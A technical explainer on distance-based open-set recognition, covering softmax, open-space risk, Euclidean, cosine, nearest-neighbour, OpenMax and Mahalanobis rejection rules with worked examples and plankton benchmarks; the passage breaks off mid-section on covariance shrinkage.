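# Distance-based open-set recognition and whether feature similarity tracks semantic similarity

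## What is open-set recognition, and what does it assume about features?

Open-set recognition (OSR) is the task of assigning an input to one of the classes a classifier learned in training, or rejecting it if it belongs to none of them. An ordinary classifier cannot reject an input, so it always picks a label from its fixed list. This works in laboratory tests where every image belongs to a listed class, but in real use the list is never complete. For example, biologists describe new species every year, and a face-matching system at a door encounters strangers.

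Many OSR methods turn an input into a list of numbers, its features, and reject the input if its features are too far from those of the training examples. This can work only if inputs that differ in meaning also have features that are far apart, and nothing guarantees that they do.

### From photograph to score

A classifier trained on labelled examples of dogs, birds and frogs has three known classes. If it receives a photograph of a raccoon, it should reject the photograph, because raccoon is an unseen class, meaning one absent from the training labels.

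The classifier is a neural network, which passes the pixels through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. The output of the layer before the last is the feature vector, $z$. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it has 2,048 entries. The last layer holds one list of weights $w_k$ for each known class and combines it with the feature vector to give that class a raw score, the logit: $\ell_k = w_k \cdot z$, usually plus a constant. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

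$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose the raccoon's logits are 4 for dog, 1 for bird and 0 for frog. Softmax gives dog a probability of about 94%. The formula has no term for "none of these", and the exponential turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was fed random noise, its top probability averaged 91%.

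Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. A clear photograph of a dog might have logits of 9, 6 and 5. Each is five points higher than the raccoon's, but the gaps between them are the same, so the probabilities are too. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed, in *Open-Set Recognition*, using the largest logit, called the maximum logit score, as the sign that an input belongs to a known class. The score is 9 for the dog and 4 for the raccoon.

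Any such score needs a threshold, and the system rejects inputs that score below it. Suppose four photographs from known classes score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and three from unseen classes score 5, 4 and 2. A threshold of 5.5 rejects all three unseen-class photographs, but also rejects one from a known class. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 keeps all the known-class photographs, but gives two unseen-class photographs a known label. These errors are called false acceptances.

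Researchers usually compare scores without fixing a threshold, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random known-class input scores as more familiar than a random unseen-class input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The four known-class and three unseen-class photographs make 12 pairs. The known-class scores of 9, 7 and 6 are each higher than all three unseen-class scores, while the 3 is higher than only the 2, so the known-class photograph scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. The digit classifier's top probability was useless as a measure of confidence, since it was high even for Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise, but it was mostly higher for real digits, so it was still useful for ranking inputs, with an AUROC of 0.90.

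The AUROC doesn't depend on how common unseen classes are, but the share of accepted inputs that come from those classes does. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of known-class inputs and 20% of unseen-class inputs. If 10 inputs in 1,000 come from unseen classes, about 2 of the 943 accepted inputs are false acceptances. If 500 do, 100 of the 575 accepted inputs are. The AUROC also doesn't measure whether accepted inputs get the correct known label, which OSR also requires, so Vaze and colleagues report classification accuracy alongside it.

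### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formalized the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), and illustrated it with the animals above. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between classes, separates the dogs from the birds and frogs. The raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the boundary, so the classifier labels it "dog", as it would anything else on that side, however far from any dog in the training data.

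The region far from all known data is what Scheirer and colleagues call open space. Their argument is that a system has no good basis for assigning any known label there, so a label in open space carries a risk of its own, over and above errors on the training examples. To define it for a single class, let $f(x) = 1$ where the system labels the feature vector $x$ "dog" and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space with the label "dog", and $S_o$ a large ball that contains $O$ and all the training dogs. The open-space risk is

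$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

or, in words, the share of the territory labelled "dog" that lies far from any known data. If the label covers 50 units of area and 45 of them are open space, the risk is 0.9. A tighter boundary that covers 8 units, 3 of them open, brings it down to 0.375. Open-set recognition then means finding the function $f$, within an allowed family $\mathcal{H}$, that minimises

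$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_\varepsilon(f)$$

where $R_\varepsilon$ is the ordinary error on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much that error counts. The restriction to an allowed family does real work here. Without it, a function that drew a tiny island round each training photograph would do well on both terms and recognise no new dog at all. Scheirer and colleagues' own solution, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first and keeps only the slab between them. A slab is much smaller than half of space, though it still runs on for ever in the remaining directions.

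Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, describe this definition of risk as qualitative because training provides no information about the unseen classes from which to calculate the actual risk. A more important limit for distance-based methods is that the definition identifies open space by position in feature space and takes the feature vectors as given. If the network places the raccoon's feature vector among those of the dogs, the raccoon is not in open space, and a system with almost no open-space risk will still classify it as a dog.

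Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is. Where the classes to be recognised are the same as the training classes, it comes to

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{training classes} + \text{test classes}}}$$

A common benchmark trains a classifier on six classes and tests it on those six plus four more, which gives an openness of 13%. Openness is calculated only from the number of classes, so adding four kinds of wild dog to an animal classifier's test set would give the same openness as adding four kinds of aircraft.

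### Neighbouring tasks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection overlaps heavily with OSR. In the broad sense, it means flagging any input that differs from the training data in class, style or quality. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, while covariate shift is a change in how images of the same classes look. OSR is concerned with semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) illustrates both shifts with a classifier of cats and dogs whose training pictures show dogs on grass. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is an example of covariate shift, and the correct label is still "dog". A fox is an example of semantic shift, and neither label is correct, even though the fox may look more like the training dogs than the dog in the raincoat does.

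If $X$ is an image and $Y$ is its class, covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y|X)$, while semantic shift changes $P(Y|X)$. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) add that $P(X)$ stays the same under semantic shift. This separates the two concepts but is hard to achieve with real photographs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that new classes bring new images with them. A detector that reacts to any change in how images look will therefore catch some unseen classes by their appearance rather than their meaning.

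Researchers disagree about how much OSR and OOD detection differ. Yang and colleagues regard them as largely the same problem, since most work on OOD detection also looks for new classes. The differences they list are mostly conventions. OSR researchers split one data set by class, while OOD researchers train on one data set and use others as the outliers. OSR discourages extra training data, and OOD detection covers a wider range of learning tasks. Vaze and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply and reserve OSR for semantic novelty. They worry about benchmarks such as CIFAR+10, in which a network trains on four classes, for example aeroplane, car, ship and truck, and must then reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. A network could do well on this test by learning what vehicles are, or by detecting differences in colour and texture between the two sets of pictures.

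Wang and colleagues tested methods from both fields on both fields' benchmarks and found that methods that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's. This result fits the view that the tasks are the same, but it could also arise if the benchmarks mix shifts in class with shifts in appearance. Wang and colleagues note that some do. For example, photographs from Places, a collection of scenes, differ from ImageNet's object photographs in both class and appearance.

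A system that merely declines to answer when it is unsure does not solve the OSR problem either, because it still assumes that every input belongs to a known class and declines when it cannot tell which. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) states the distinction as "Uncertain is not unknown". A blurred photograph that could be a bird or a frog is uncertain, whereas the raccoon is unknown even though the classifier gave "dog" a score of 94%.

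### An easy case: irises measured by hand

The idea that unseen classes lie far from known ones is older than deep learning, and with some data it is true. A data set published by the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936 gives four measurements for each of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. Suppose a classifier is trained only on *versicolor* and *virginica* and is then given a *setosa*. Petals of the two known species are 3.0 to 6.9 centimetres long, while those of *setosa* are at most 1.9. On a plot of petal length against sepal length, the *setosa* flowers form a group far from the others, and almost any rule that rejects distant points will reject them.

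This is easy because petal length has a value for every iris, including species the classifier wasn't trained on, and because it happens to differ between species. The choice of measurement matters, since with sepal width alone, most of the *setosa* flowers would fall within the range of the other two species and be accepted as known.

A neural network chooses its own measurements, and training selects them for one purpose, to tell the known classes apart. A feature that separates dogs from birds and frogs will survive. Nothing in training rewards a feature that separates dogs from raccoons, so the network may have no equivalent of petal length for the animal that matters. (According to the familiarity hypothesis, one account of what happens instead, networks mostly register that familiar features are missing.)

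### Three assumptions

Carrying the iris picture over to learned features requires three assumptions:

1. Known classes form clusters in feature space.
2. Unseen classes fall outside those clusters.
3. Distance in feature space grows with difference in meaning.

Clustering allows a method to summarise a class by a single point. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) represents each known animal by its class mean, the average feature vector of its examples, and measures a new photograph's distance from each mean. The mean is a poor summary when a class forms several clusters instead of one compact group. Geng and colleagues plotted handwritten digits and found that "1" and "5" each formed more than one cluster, presumably because people write them in different ways. The mean of two clusters can lie in the empty space between them, where examples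 of an unseen class should stand out.

Tight clusters do not ensure that unseen classes fall outside them. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, report that the features of known classes tend to occupy space that should be left for unknown ones, which is why many distance-based methods train the network to pack each known class more closely. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with the cats', and a distance-based score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Training on three classes is an extreme case, because a network can tell cats from trucks without learning much about cats. Larger networks with broader training did better in their tests, but the overlap shrank slowly and did not vanish.

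The assumption that distance follows meaning is the most ambitious, and it conflicts with the assumption that unseen classes are separated from known ones. Rejection would work even if unseen classes lay outside the known clusters in no meaningful order, with raccoons further from dogs than aeroplanes are, although the size of a distance would then not indicate similarity in meaning. The more closely distance does follow meaning, the less separation there is between closely related classes. A wolf should then land very close to the dogs, and a method that rejects only distant inputs will accept it.

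Testing the third assumption also requires some care about the word "similar", which can refer to at least three different things.

| Kind of similarity | What it compares | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | How alike two images look | Pixels, image descriptors, human judgement |
| Feature | How close two feature vectors lie | A stated distance measure |
| Semantic | How close two concepts are in meaning | A taxonomy, shared attributes, human judgement |

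The three can differ. A dolphin looks like a shark, but a zoological taxonomy places it nearer to a cow. Measures of semantic distance can also overlap with visual similarity. Vaze and colleagues measure semantic distance between ImageNet classes by the length of the path between them in the database's concept tree, which doesn't use images. For bird species, they compare labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, which mostly describe how a bird looks.

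Recent papers often treat feature similarity as semantic similarity without saying so. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a system that identifies drones by their radio signals and rejects those too far from every known type. It calls the learned feature space a "semantic space", though it measures feature similarity there. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of how backgrounds affect object recognition, defines the "semantic distance" between two ImageNet classes by comparing their weights in the last layer of ten trained classifiers, on the grounds that visually and semantically related classes lie close together there. It also uses the term "visual-semantic axis", which is more accurate. Averaging over ten networks makes the measure more stable, but it still measures what the networks learned. Testing whether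 feature distance tracks semantic similarity requires an independent measure, such as a taxonomy or people's own judgements.

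## How do Euclidean, cosine and nearest-neighbour distances flag an unseen class?

Feature similarity depends on how a system measures distance. The simplest open-set methods use Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the distance to the nearest training examples, and the procedure is much the same for all three:

1. Train a classifier on the known classes, or take a ready-made network, and compute a feature vector for every training image.
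2. Store the mean vector of each class, or store all the training vectors.
3. Compute the feature vector of a new image and find its smallest distance to a stored vector.
4. Reject the image if that distance exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, give it the label of the nearest stored vector.

The threshold is often set using known-class images that were not used in training. An engineer computes their distances and picks the value that 95% of them fall below, so the system will wrongly reject about one known-class image in twenty. Training images would give too strict a threshold, because the network has been fitted to them and they tend to lie closer to their class means than new images do. The calculation includes no images from unseen classes, so it doesn't estimate how often the system will wrongly accept them.

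### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Between a feature vector $z$ and the mean $\mu_c$ of class $c$, it is

$$d_c(z) = \lVert z - \mu_c \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \mu_{c,i})^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(z, \mu_c) = \frac{z \cdot \mu_c}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert \mu_c \rVert}$$

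Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A higher value means greater similarity, so the system rejects an image if its highest cosine similarity is below the threshold. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) uses this rule to identify people by their vein patterns, with one stored vector for each enrolled person.

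Suppose a network computes only two features and has two known classes, cats with a mean of (4, 0) and trucks with a mean of (0, 4). It accepts an image whose features are within a Euclidean distance of 2 from either mean or, if it uses cosine similarity, have a similarity of at least 0.9 to either mean.

| Image | Feature vector | Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
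| Cat | (3, 1) | 1.41, accepted | 0.95, accepted |
| Bicycle | (1, 1) | 3.16, rejected | 0.71, rejected |
| Fox | (3.5, 1.5) | 1.58, accepted | 0.92, accepted |
| Fog | (0.4, 0.05) | 3.60, rejected | 0.99, accepted |

Both measures handle the cat and the bicycle correctly, and both wrongly accept the fox, whose features resemble a cat's. A Euclidean threshold of 1.5 would reject the fox, but also every cat between 1.5 and 2 from their mean. Euclidean distance rejects the fog because its vector is short and so lies far from both means, but cosine distance accepts it because the vector points in almost the same direction as the mean for cats.

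### Why a bounded region limits open-space risk

The Euclidean rule accepts images whose features fall inside either of two discs of radius 2, which have a total area of about 25. That area stays the same however far the rest of feature space extends, so the system cannot give a known label to an image whose features are nothing like the training data. This limits open-space risk, the share of the labelled region that lies far from any known example. The rule still labels the fox a cat, because the fox's features lie inside the disc for cats.

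The cosine rule accepts a wedge about 52 degrees wide around each mean, extending outwards without limit. The two wedges cover an area of about 90 within 10 units of the origin and about 9,000 within 100 units. Because the wedges keep widening, nearly all the area labelled "cat" lies far from any cat. A vector at (400, 50) has the same cosine similarity as the fog, 0.99, though it lies 399 units from the mean.

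Scaling every vector to length 1 does not remove the problem. For two such vectors, $u$ and $v$, the measures are interchangeable, because

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

and a cosine threshold of 0.9 is the same as a Euclidean threshold of 0.45. The scaled vectors all lie on a sphere, where the accepted region is bounded, but each point on the sphere stands for every original vector in that direction, short or long.

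### Distance to the nearest training examples

Because a class can form several clusters, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the training vectors themselves instead of a mean. They scale each vector to length 1, $\hat z = z / \lVert z \rVert$, sort the stored vectors by their distance from the new one, and take the distance to the $k$-th closest:

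$$r_k(\hat z) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The system rejects the image if $r_k$ exceeds a threshold that keeps, for example, 95% of known-class images. With $k = 1$, a single odd training image would be enough for the system to accept images near it, while a larger $k$ requires more training images to be nearby. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet, which has about a thousand training images per class.

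The distance $r_k$ also gives an estimate of how densely the known data fill a region. A ball just large enough to contain $k$ of the $n$ training vectors holds a share $k/n$ of the data, and dividing by the size of the ball gives the density:

$$\hat p(\hat z) = \frac{k}{c \, n \, r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of entries in the feature vector and $c$ is a constant. The exponent is $m-1$ because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ gives the same decisions as the optimal rule for these estimated densities, assuming outliers are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions. The fox violates that assumption because unseen classes gather near known classes that share their features.

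Sun and colleagues set the threshold to keep 95% of known-class images and counted how many outliers it accepted. With a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, their method accepted an average of 29% of outliers across five outlier sets, compared with 58% for the top softmax probability. On ImageNet, the average was 55%, ranging from 11% for close-up textures to 78% for photographs of places. These outlier sets differ from the training images in appearance as well as in class. A harder test used CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of object in similar small photographs. Even with a network trained to form tighter clusters, the method accepted 39% of these outliers, compared with 11% on the five easier sets.

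Scaling the feature vectors to unit length cut the share of outliers accepted from about 99% to 38% in an ImageNet test. Known-class images had longer feature vectors than outliers, and long vectors can be far apart even when they belong to known classes. For example, two vectors of length 10 that point 60 degrees apart are 10 units from each other, while a vector of length 1 that points midway between them is only 9.1 units from each. Without scaling, the short vector therefore looks more familiar than either long one. Scaling improved detection even though it leaves the accepted region unbounded in the original feature space.

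Outliers may not always have shorter feature vectors. *COSTARR* (2025) points out that PostMax, a recent method that divides logits by the length of the feature vector, relies on the observation that outliers have longer ones.

Sun and colleagues got almost the same ImageNet results with a random 1% of the training vectors as with all of them, after reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10.

### The distance-ratio rule

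Another nearest-neighbour rule compares two distances instead of setting a limit on one. It finds the nearest training vector, $t$, and the nearest training vector from any other class, $u$, and computes

$$R = \frac{\lVert z - t \rVert}{\lVert z - u \rVert}$$

The system gives the image the label of $t$ if $R$ is at most a threshold $T$ between 0 and 1, and otherwise rejects it. In the example, with the two means as the only stored vectors and $T$ set to 0.5, the cat's ratio is 1.41/4.24, or 0.33, so the system accepts it. The bicycle is equally far from both means, so its ratio is 1 and the system rejects it. The system also rejects the fog, at 0.91, but still accepts the fox, at 0.37.

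The rule bounds the accepted region without setting an absolute limit on distance. Far from all the training data, the distances to $t$ and $u$ become almost equal, so the ratio approaches 1. The vector at (400, 50), which the cosine rule accepted, has a ratio of 0.99. In the example, the region labelled "cat" is a disc of radius 3.77. Its size depends on the gap between the known classes rather than on how much cats vary, so if the truck mean were further away, the system would accept more unfamiliar things as cats.

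An image can also have a high ratio because it falls between two known classes. For example, an image of a dog that looks like a cross between two known breeds may lie close to both and have a ratio near 1. In Boult and colleagues' terms, the image is uncertain rather than unknown, but the rule still rejects it.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) uses distance to add a probability for "unknown", which softmax lacks. Its method, OpenMax, measures distances between vectors of logits rather than between the feature vectors of the previous layer. Bendale and Boult reason that an image raises the logits of related classes together. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks and whales, but not for birds or baseballs. An image with a high logit for hammerhead but the wrong pattern in the other logits is therefore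 probably not a hammerhead.

The preparation takes two steps for each known class $j$:

1. Average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean activation vector, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. The fit has a shift $\tau_j$, a scale $\lambda_j$ and a shape $\kappa_j$, and turns a new image's distance $d_j$ into a probability that it is an outlier for the class:

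$$F_j(d_j) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d_j - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$

for distances above $\tau_j$, and zero below it. Since each class has its own fit, the same distance can be normal for a varied class and extreme for a uniform one.

To classify a new image, OpenMax ranks its logits and reduces the top $\alpha$ of them. The logit in rank $i$, for class $j$, shrinks by the factor

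$$\omega_j = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F_j(d_j)$$

so the leading classes lose most. The amounts removed add up to a new logit for "unknown":

$$\hat\ell_0 = \sum_j \ell_j (1 - \omega_j)$$

Softmax then converts the revised logits, including the new one, into probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a separate threshold.

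The raccoon from earlier had logits of 4 for dog, 1 for bird and 0 for frog, which softmax turned into a 94% probability of dog. Suppose $\alpha$ is 3 and the Weibull fits give a 0.9 probability that the raccoon is an outlier for each class. The dog logit falls from 4 to 1.6 and the bird logit from 1 to 0.7. The amounts removed are added to give "unknown" a logit of 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 65% and dog 22%, so the system rejects the raccoon. If the raccoon's logits had followed the usual pattern for a dog, the outlier probability for that class would have been near zero, and dog would have kept over 90% probability.

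Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet, an early image network, on 80,000 images: 50,000 from ImageNet's 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that the organisers had dropped from an earlier edition, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are algorithm-generated patterns that people cannot recognise but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold (4.3 percentage points) and 9,847 more than the network with no rejection (12.3 points). Its F-measure, which combines missed and false recognitions, was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine.

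When the Weibull fit used more than 20 distances, OpenMax rejected more unseen and fooling images, but it also rejected so many known-class images that its F-measure fell.

Bendale and Boult compared Euclidean distance, cosine distance and a weighted combination of the two. The combination performed marginally better than either alone. They objected to cosine distance on its own because it may accept points that are far from the mean in Euclidean distance but at a small angle to it. Their proof that OpenMax limits open-space risk depends on the outlier probability rising with distance from the mean. They acknowledged that an unseen kind of shark may still produce logits too similar to a known shark's for OpenMax to reject it.

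OpenMax has done less well in later tests. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports an ImageNet test in which OpenMax had an AUROC of 0.76, about the same as the top softmax probability (0.77) and well below the maximum logit score (0.85). In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, OpenMax scored 0.925 and the top softmax probability 0.931 with a network trained on African animals, and 0.916 and 0.912 with one trained on Swedish animals. The original test may have been more favourable partly because fooling images made up half of what OpenMax had to reject.

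### Plankton that the classifier has never seen

Automatic cameras in the sea photograph bubbles, debris and species that are missing from the training data. In *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on two Baltic Sea collections, one of about 24,000 zooplankton images and one of about 63,000 phytoplankton images. They trained on 12 zooplankton classes or 40 phytoplankton classes, treated the rest as unseen, and repeated this five times with different classes left out.

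The methods tested include OpenMax, ArcFace and Class Anchored Clustering (CAC). ArcFace trains a network to separate classes by angle, then labels an image by its highest cosine similarity to 100 stored images from each class. CAC trains a network to gather each class around a fixed point. It multiplies the Euclidean distance to each class centre by a factor that shrinks when that centre is much nearer than the others, which combines a distance limit with a comparison like the one in the ratio rule. The table gives the results with ResNet-18, a small image network, and one threshold for all classes.

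| Method | Zooplankton: known images labelled correctly | Zooplankton: unseen images rejected | Phytoplankton: known images labelled correctly | Phytoplankton: unseen images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 94.6% | 64.8% | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| ArcFace | 93.8% | 72.4% | 93.2% | 73.7% |
| CAC | 96.1% | 75.9% | 95.0% | 72.9% |

Even the best method gave a known label to about a quarter of the unseen images. The rejection rates for zooplankton had a standard deviation of 18 to 19 percentage points across the five repeats, more than the gap between the best and worst methods. The choice of left-out species apparently mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the distance measure, because each method trained its network differently.

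*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 methods, including OpenMax and nearest neighbours, on images from a bay in southern China. The best was ViM, which measures how much of a feature vector falls outside the main directions of the known data and combines the result with the logits. Its advantage was larger on bubbles, particles and pictures unrelated to plankton than on unfamiliar plankton.

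### Choosing the threshold

Classes differ in how widely their examples spread, so one threshold may be too loose for a compact class and too strict for a varied one. Kareinen and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each class, set at the same quantile of that class's own scores, but this had no consistent benefit. For ArcFace, it raised the share of unseen phytoplankton rejected from 74% to 80% but lowered the share for unseen zooplankton from 72% to 64%. Once the quantile is chosen, the thresholds can be calculated from known-class images alone, but Kareinen and colleagues also used images from unseen classes to choose the quantile.

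If no such images exist, known classes can stand in for them. The vein-recognition system leaves some people out of its enrolled set, treats them as strangers, and picks the threshold that best separates them from enrolled people. How well the threshold works on real strangers then depends on how closely they resemble the people left out.

The best threshold also depends on the purpose of the system. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, measured how thresholds affect estimates of how common each species is. On the Baltic zooplankton, the threshold on the top softmax probability that best detected images from unseen classes kept only 43% of known-class images, and the error in the estimated proportions was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold chosen to estimate the proportions accurately kept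 92% of known-class images and reduced the error to 0.12.

With thresholds chosen in this way, Euclidean distance to the class mean gave the most accurate proportions for plankton from a Swiss lake. Its error was 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the top softmax probability, although the softmax score had the higher AUROC. False acceptances can distort such estimates badly because they are not spread evenly over the known classes. When Chen and colleagues turned rejection off for the Baltic zooplankton, the classifier labelled most of the unseen bivalves as gastropods, so a sample with many young mussels would appear to contain many snails.

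## What does Mahalanobis distance add, and when does it fail?

Euclidean distance counts a deviation of two units the same in every direction, although images of a known class usually vary a lot in some directions of feature space and very little in others. Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician who published it in 1936, counts a deviation for less where the data normally vary more. For a feature vector $z$ and a class mean $\mu$, its square is

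$$d^2(z, \mu) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and, elsewhere, a measure of how each pair of features varies together. Suppose there are two features that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The offsets (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The first offset is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary, and the second is four, which is very rare.

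The matrix also accounts for features that rise and fall together. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the squared distance is 1.1 for the offset (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1), because these features usually move in the same direction.

A threshold on Mahalanobis distance draws an ellipse around each class mean instead of a circle. The ellipse has a finite area, so the rule limits open-space risk, as the Euclidean rule does. It can also correct some of the Euclidean rule's mistakes. In the earlier example, the mean for cats was (4, 0), and the Euclidean rule accepted both a cat at (3, 1) and a fox at (3.5, 1.5). If the variances are 1 and 0.25, the cat's squared distance is 5 and the fox's is 9.25, so a threshold of 6 separates them. But if the variances are swapped, the cat's squared distance is 5 and the fox's is 3.25, so the fox looks more familiar than the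 cat. Mahalanobis distance helps only if unseen classes deviate in directions where the known classes vary little.

### A Gaussian for each class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought this distance to trained neural networks. Their method computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, from the deviations of the $N$ training vectors from their own class means:

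$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

It then rejects an image if its squared distance to the nearest class mean exceeds a threshold.

The justification comes from Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud of points. If all the clouds have the same covariance, the log density of class $c$ at $z$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2} d^2(z, \mu_c)$ plus a constant. Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities. The term $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ appears in the density of every class, so it cancels, which leaves

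$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot z + b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot z + b_k}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of images that belong to class $c$. This is the softmax formula. The cancelled term is what makes the density fall as $z$ moves away from all the classes. Without it, softmax can give a high probability to a vector that is far from every known example, while Mahalanobis distance will reject it.

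Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. This doesn't follow from the algebra, because a softmax classifier can also work well with non-Gaussian features. As indirect support, they report that labelling each image by its nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax on three data sets.

They also added two refinements. The first changes every pixel of a new image by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction reduces the distance to the nearest class mean, and then measures the distance again. This made known-class images and outliers easier to separate. The second computes a distance at several layers of the network, each with its own means and covariance, and adds them up with learned weights. The table shows the effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data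 set) as outliers. The threshold keeps 95% of known-class images. ODIN is an earlier method that also perturbs images but uses softmax probabilities.

| Score | Outliers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 32% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 87% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55% | 0.939 |
| With perturbation | 92% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 91% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96% | 0.991 |

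These tests covered large shifts. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, and the outliers came from a different dataset, such as one of house numbers or scenes, so the outliers differed from the known images in both appearance and class. The main results leave out the harder pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

Lee and colleagues also set the layer weights and perturbation size using 1,000 images from the outlier dataset they tested on. An open-set system would not have such images. When they used artificially altered images of known classes instead, the share of house-number images that a CIFAR-100 network rejected fell from 92% to 42%.

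The class means and covariance also make it easy to add a new class from labelled examples, because the network needs no further training. Lee and colleagues started with half of CIFAR-100's classes and added the rest one by one. On a measure that combines accuracy on old and new classes, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.40, compared with 0.33 for both Euclidean distance and a retrained softmax layer.

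### Estimating the covariance from few examples

For the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A set of $n$ examples varies around its mean in at most $n - 1$ directions. Most ImageNet classes have 1,300 training images, so a separate matrix for one of these classes would have zero variance in more than a third of all directions and therefore no inverse. A matrix shared by all classes uses the full training set of more than a million images.

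Sharing a covariance estimate across classes is not enough when the whole training set is small. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a system that sorts users' requests by purpose and has only five examples of each purpose. Mahalanobis distance performed poorly when the covariance was estimated from 60 examples. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, gives no weight to directions in which the examples don't vary, so a new input can deviate by any amount in those directions without raising its distance.

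Shrinkage is a better remedy. It mixes the estimated matrix with one that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{m}\,I$$

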